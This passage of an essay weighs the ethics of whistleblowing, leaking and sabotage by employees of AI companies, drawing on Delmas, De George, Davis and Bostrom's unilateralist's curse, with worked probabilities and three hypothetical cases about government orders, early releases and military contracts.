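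Davis's account oddly limits whistleblowing to current insiders, so Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI before criticising it, would not count as a whistleblower. But a researcher who helped to train a model has contributed to whatever it does, and resigning doesn't undo that.

Ceva and Bocchiola offer a third approach, which treats reporting as part of everyone's job and a way for an organisation to correct itself. This suits safety researchers, whose employers pay them to find problems. Jing objects in *Speaking Truth to Power* that the approach relies on organisations that already work well, and that the hard cases arise where reporting has failed.

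### Disclosing a government's secrets

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) discusses people who take classified information without permission and make it public. She rejects several common explanations of why this is wrong. Leakers may break a promise, but a promise can't oblige someone to hide everything. They may be disloyal, but their motives don't settle whether they acted rightly. They may do harm, but governments often exaggerate the harm, and careful editing can reduce it.

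Delmas's remaining objection to leaking is that citizens of a democracy have collectively decided who controls state secrets, and a leaker overrides that decision. She calls this "political vigilantism" and considers it wrong unless it is outweighed, which she thinks it might be under three conditions. The secret must conceal serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions to limit the harm, including editing the material and choosing recipients carefully.

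A lawful policy can meet the first of these conditions. Federal judges disagreed about whether the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed was legal, but Delmas thinks his justification doesn't depend on who was right, because the public should have known that the programme existed. Under her account, an AI employee who learned that the government was secretly using a model for mass surveillance could have a justification even without proof of a crime.

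Her presumption against leaking covers only classified information. If an official privately asks a company to delay a model and nobody classifies the request, an employee who reveals it breaks a confidence owed to the employer. That is less serious than overriding a democratic decision about state secrets, though it may still get the employee fired.

### What happens when anyone can act alone

At an AI company, a hundred people may have access to the same alarming test results. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is a problem even if all of them are conscientious. Everyone makes honest mistakes about whether an action would do good. If any one of them can act alone, the person who acts will be whoever overestimates the benefits most. The more people who can act, the larger that person's error is likely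 to be.

If each of N employees has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking a disclosure is justified, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 employees and a 2% chance each, that is about 87%. If at least five have to agree before anyone discloses, it falls to about 5%.

The safeguard makes disclosure less likely even when it would be right. Suppose each of the 100 has only a 5% chance of recognizing that disclosure is right and acting on it. Disclosure is almost certain if one person is enough, but the chance is only about 56% if five are required.

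| People who must agree | Chance of a wrong disclosure (2% each) | Chance of a right disclosure (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 87% | 99% |
| **2** | 60% | 96% |
| **3** | 32% | 88% |
| **4** | 14% | 74% |
| **5** | 5% | 56% |

The number of employees who should have to agree before disclosing depends on whether a wrong disclosure or a wrong silence does more damage. If disclosure is right half the time and both mistakes are equally harmful, requiring four people to agree does the least damage under these assumptions. If a wrong silence is ten times as bad, it is better to let anyone act alone.

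Employees can seldom set such a rule for their colleagues, but they can be stricter with themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. First, people can share their evidence and reasoning before acting. Second, they can require the benefit to look larger before they act. In one version of the model, where a typical error in judging the benefit is 1 unit, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the benefit looks positive. If four people could act, each should wait until the benefit looks like at least 1 unit. Third, they can defer to the group while continuing to disagree, for example by acting only if they think a majority of those able to act would vote for it.

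One objection to that last suggestion is that it would have counted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, since most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted no. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the rest. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Including outsiders makes sense when a secret affects the public, but an employee can easily imagine that the public would agree with them.

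### Shared mistakes and fear

The numbers in the table apply only if people make mistakes independently, and colleagues who read the same memo and talk to each other don't. Suppose a misleading test result circulates one time in ten, and each of the 100 employees who sees it has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. The rest of the time, nobody makes this mistake. Each person's average chance of error is still 2%, but the chance of a wrong disclosure is now about 10%, whether disclosure requires one person or five. Requiring five signatures from the same team may therefore add little protection. A signature from somebody who examined the evidence separately, or who disagreed at first, adds more.

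Fear of losing their jobs can instead keep people quiet when disclosure is right. If it silences four out of five people who see that disclosure is right, each person's chance of acting falls from 5% to 1%. If one person is enough, disclosure still happens about 63% of the time, but if it takes five, the chance is about one in 300. Bostrom and colleagues accept that urging people to conform makes matters worse where they already hold back too much.

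Protecting the first person who speaks up may not lead colleagues to support them. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) mathematically models how colleagues in Britain's health service decide whether to support a whistleblower. In the model, protecting the whistleblower's job has no effect on that decision, at least for violations that outsiders can't easily verify. Support collapses when too many colleagues are themselves implicated, and it collapses sooner when managers have more power over careers. This result is theoretical, but the mechanism is plausible at a company where everyone has worked on the product.

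AI companies seem to have both problems, since many people have access to dangerous information and some are afraid to discuss it. The best response is to set a different standard for disclosure depending on who receives the information. One worried employee should feel free to go to a board member or a regulator, because the main harm from a mistaken report is the time spent checking it. Publishing details that can't be taken back should require much more agreement, preferably from people who reached the same conclusion independently.

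### Seven questions

An employee can turn all of this into a set of questions, starting with those that are usually quicker to answer and can make a drastic step unnecessary.

1. **Is it an order or a request?** An employee can ask management to refuse a request or a contract term, but can only ask it to challenge or negotiate a binding order.
2. **Is it lawful?** The employee should check the company's safety framework as well as the statutes. A lawful decision can still be a terrible one.
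3. **What does the decision-maker know that I do not?** The employee should work out which fact would change their mind and ask whether the decision-maker has it. A refusal to answer may be a cover for weak reasons, but it may also be a legal duty.
4. **How grave and how reversible is the harm?** The employee should compare the harm from the decision with the harm from delaying or reversing it. Possible deaths justify going further than lost revenue does.
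5. **Who inside has not yet heard?** The person with the final say may not know about the objection, as with Challenger. A manager's refusal is not the company's last word if the board could overrule it.
6. **Which lawful recipient could act?** A regulator or a court may be able to stop something. A journalist can only make it known, usually at greater risk to the employee.
7. **What will my act cost others?** Colleagues may lose their jobs or face prosecution, and attackers may learn something useful. The employee should also ask who else could take the same step, and why they haven't.

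### A withdrawal order that staff think baseless

An engineer at Anthropic on the evening of June 12 might think the jailbreak behind the order is trivial. But the order is binding, and even if it is invalid, the engineer can't establish that by leaving foreign customers connected.

The engineer knows how minor the exposed flaws are, but can't rule out that officials know something about who was trying to exploit the model. The withdrawal is easy to reverse, but an attack that a hospital's security team fails to prevent while the model is withdrawn would not be.

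The company's lawyers are probably the people who most need to hear from the engineer, because they would need specific, dated examples of harm to challenge the order or ask for exemptions. Members of Congress could also demand an explanation. Secretly restoring access would put colleagues at risk of prosecution and give officials a good reason to distrust the company.

So the engineer should comply, collect evidence and urge the company to sue. If shutting out foreign colleagues seems intolerable, the engineer can openly refuse and accept the risk of being fired. Under De George's later wording, the engineer might also be allowed to argue publicly about the harm to customers once internal channels have failed, provided the details of the jailbreak are left out.

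### A request for an early release that staff think dangerous

The safety researcher from the earlier example, whose company gets a private White House request to release a model six weeks early, has more room to object. She should make sure her managers know they can refuse, and check whether the early release would violate the company's safety framework.

Officials may have a good reason for the request. If they know that a hostile government already has a similar model, defenders may need this one immediately. She can ask whether that is their reason without asking for the intelligence behind it. But the harm could be grave and only partly reversible, because withdrawing the model later would not undo earlier attacks.

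Six weeks is enough time to work through the company's channels if she doesn't wait for each one to finish. She might give her managers a few days, then write to the board's safety committee while Compliance is still considering her complaint. If the law covers the danger, the attorney general is the obvious person to tell outside the company.

If all this fails, De George would permit her to go public, but he would consider it her duty only if her evidence would persuade an impartial observer and publicity was likely to stop the release. Davis would ask what she had contributed. If her managers want her signature on a report calling the model safe, she should refuse, whether or not she goes to the press. If she does speak publicly, she can report the skipped tests without describing the attacks the model can carry out.

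### A contract use that staff think wrong

Suppose a company is about to accept "all lawful uses" in a military contract, and an engineer thinks this would let officials build detailed profiles of ordinary Americans. The company can still decline before it signs, so timing matters more than in the other cases, as Alex Turner found at Google.

The use is probably lawful, and the engineer's complaint is that the law allows it. The decision-maker may know about safeguards in the contract that most staff haven't read, so the engineer should ask to see the exact wording or ask for someone trusted to read it. The harm would be hard to reverse once the files existed. It would also be hard to document in the way De George requires, because the argument is mainly about how much privacy people should have, and no test result will convince an impartial observer on that question.

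Davis's account gives better guidance. An engineer who thinks the surveillance is seriously wrong has a strong reason not to build it and can ask for other work. They can also organise a joint letter with colleagues at other companies or take the matter to Congress.

An engineer who thinks the company is wrong to refuse the contract should go through the same questions. That engineer might worry that soldiers will get a worse tool, and can also take that argument to management and Congress. Neither engineer may quietly change what the model does for the military.

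### Sabotage and classified leaks

Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or falsifying a test, is the hardest option to justify under these accounts. De George requires workers to tell their superiors, and Davis argues for a duty to reveal what one knows. Delmas defends leakers because they give the public something to debate, whereas a saboteur decides the outcome and hides that anyone decided it.

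The unilateralist's curse also applies to sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same when any member of a group can spoil a project, except that the most pessimistic member decides. If each of 20 engineers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a release must be sabotaged, the chance that at least one tries is about 64%. Sabotage can also leave a model with faults that nobody else knows to look for.

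Even in the strongest case for sabotage, an emergency in which a system is about to kill people and nobody with authority will answer in time, an employee who can secretly disable the system can usually switch it off openly and explain why. Colleagues can then check the decision and reverse it if it was a mistake. Secrecy would be easier to defend only if the people in charge intended the killing and would restart the system at once.

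An employee who has seen only a small part of the evidence can't easily judge what leaking classified material would reveal, and people may have risked their lives to obtain the information. Leaking a government test of a model's hacking ability could also show attackers what to try. Delmas nonetheless thinks some leaks are justified, and she doesn't require the leaker to accept punishment or even give their name.

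Her best argument is that the lawful routes can be closed. Before Snowden, the NSA official Thomas Drake had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before the trial, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2018) argues that official oversight may also fail because extending secrecy to the overseers "only creates another layer of unobserved actors". If officials, the company and a congressional committee have all secretly approved a programme, an employee who reports it to them tells them nothing new.

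This argument is persuasive when the secret is the existence of a policy that voters would want to debate, such as using a model for domestic mass surveillance. It is much weaker when the secret is a model's test scores or a method of attack, which the public doesn't need to debate the policy. Even in the stronger case, the employee would still be committing a serious crime, and should first ask why lawful disclosure would fail, reveal as little as possible and work with a journalist who will check and edit the material.
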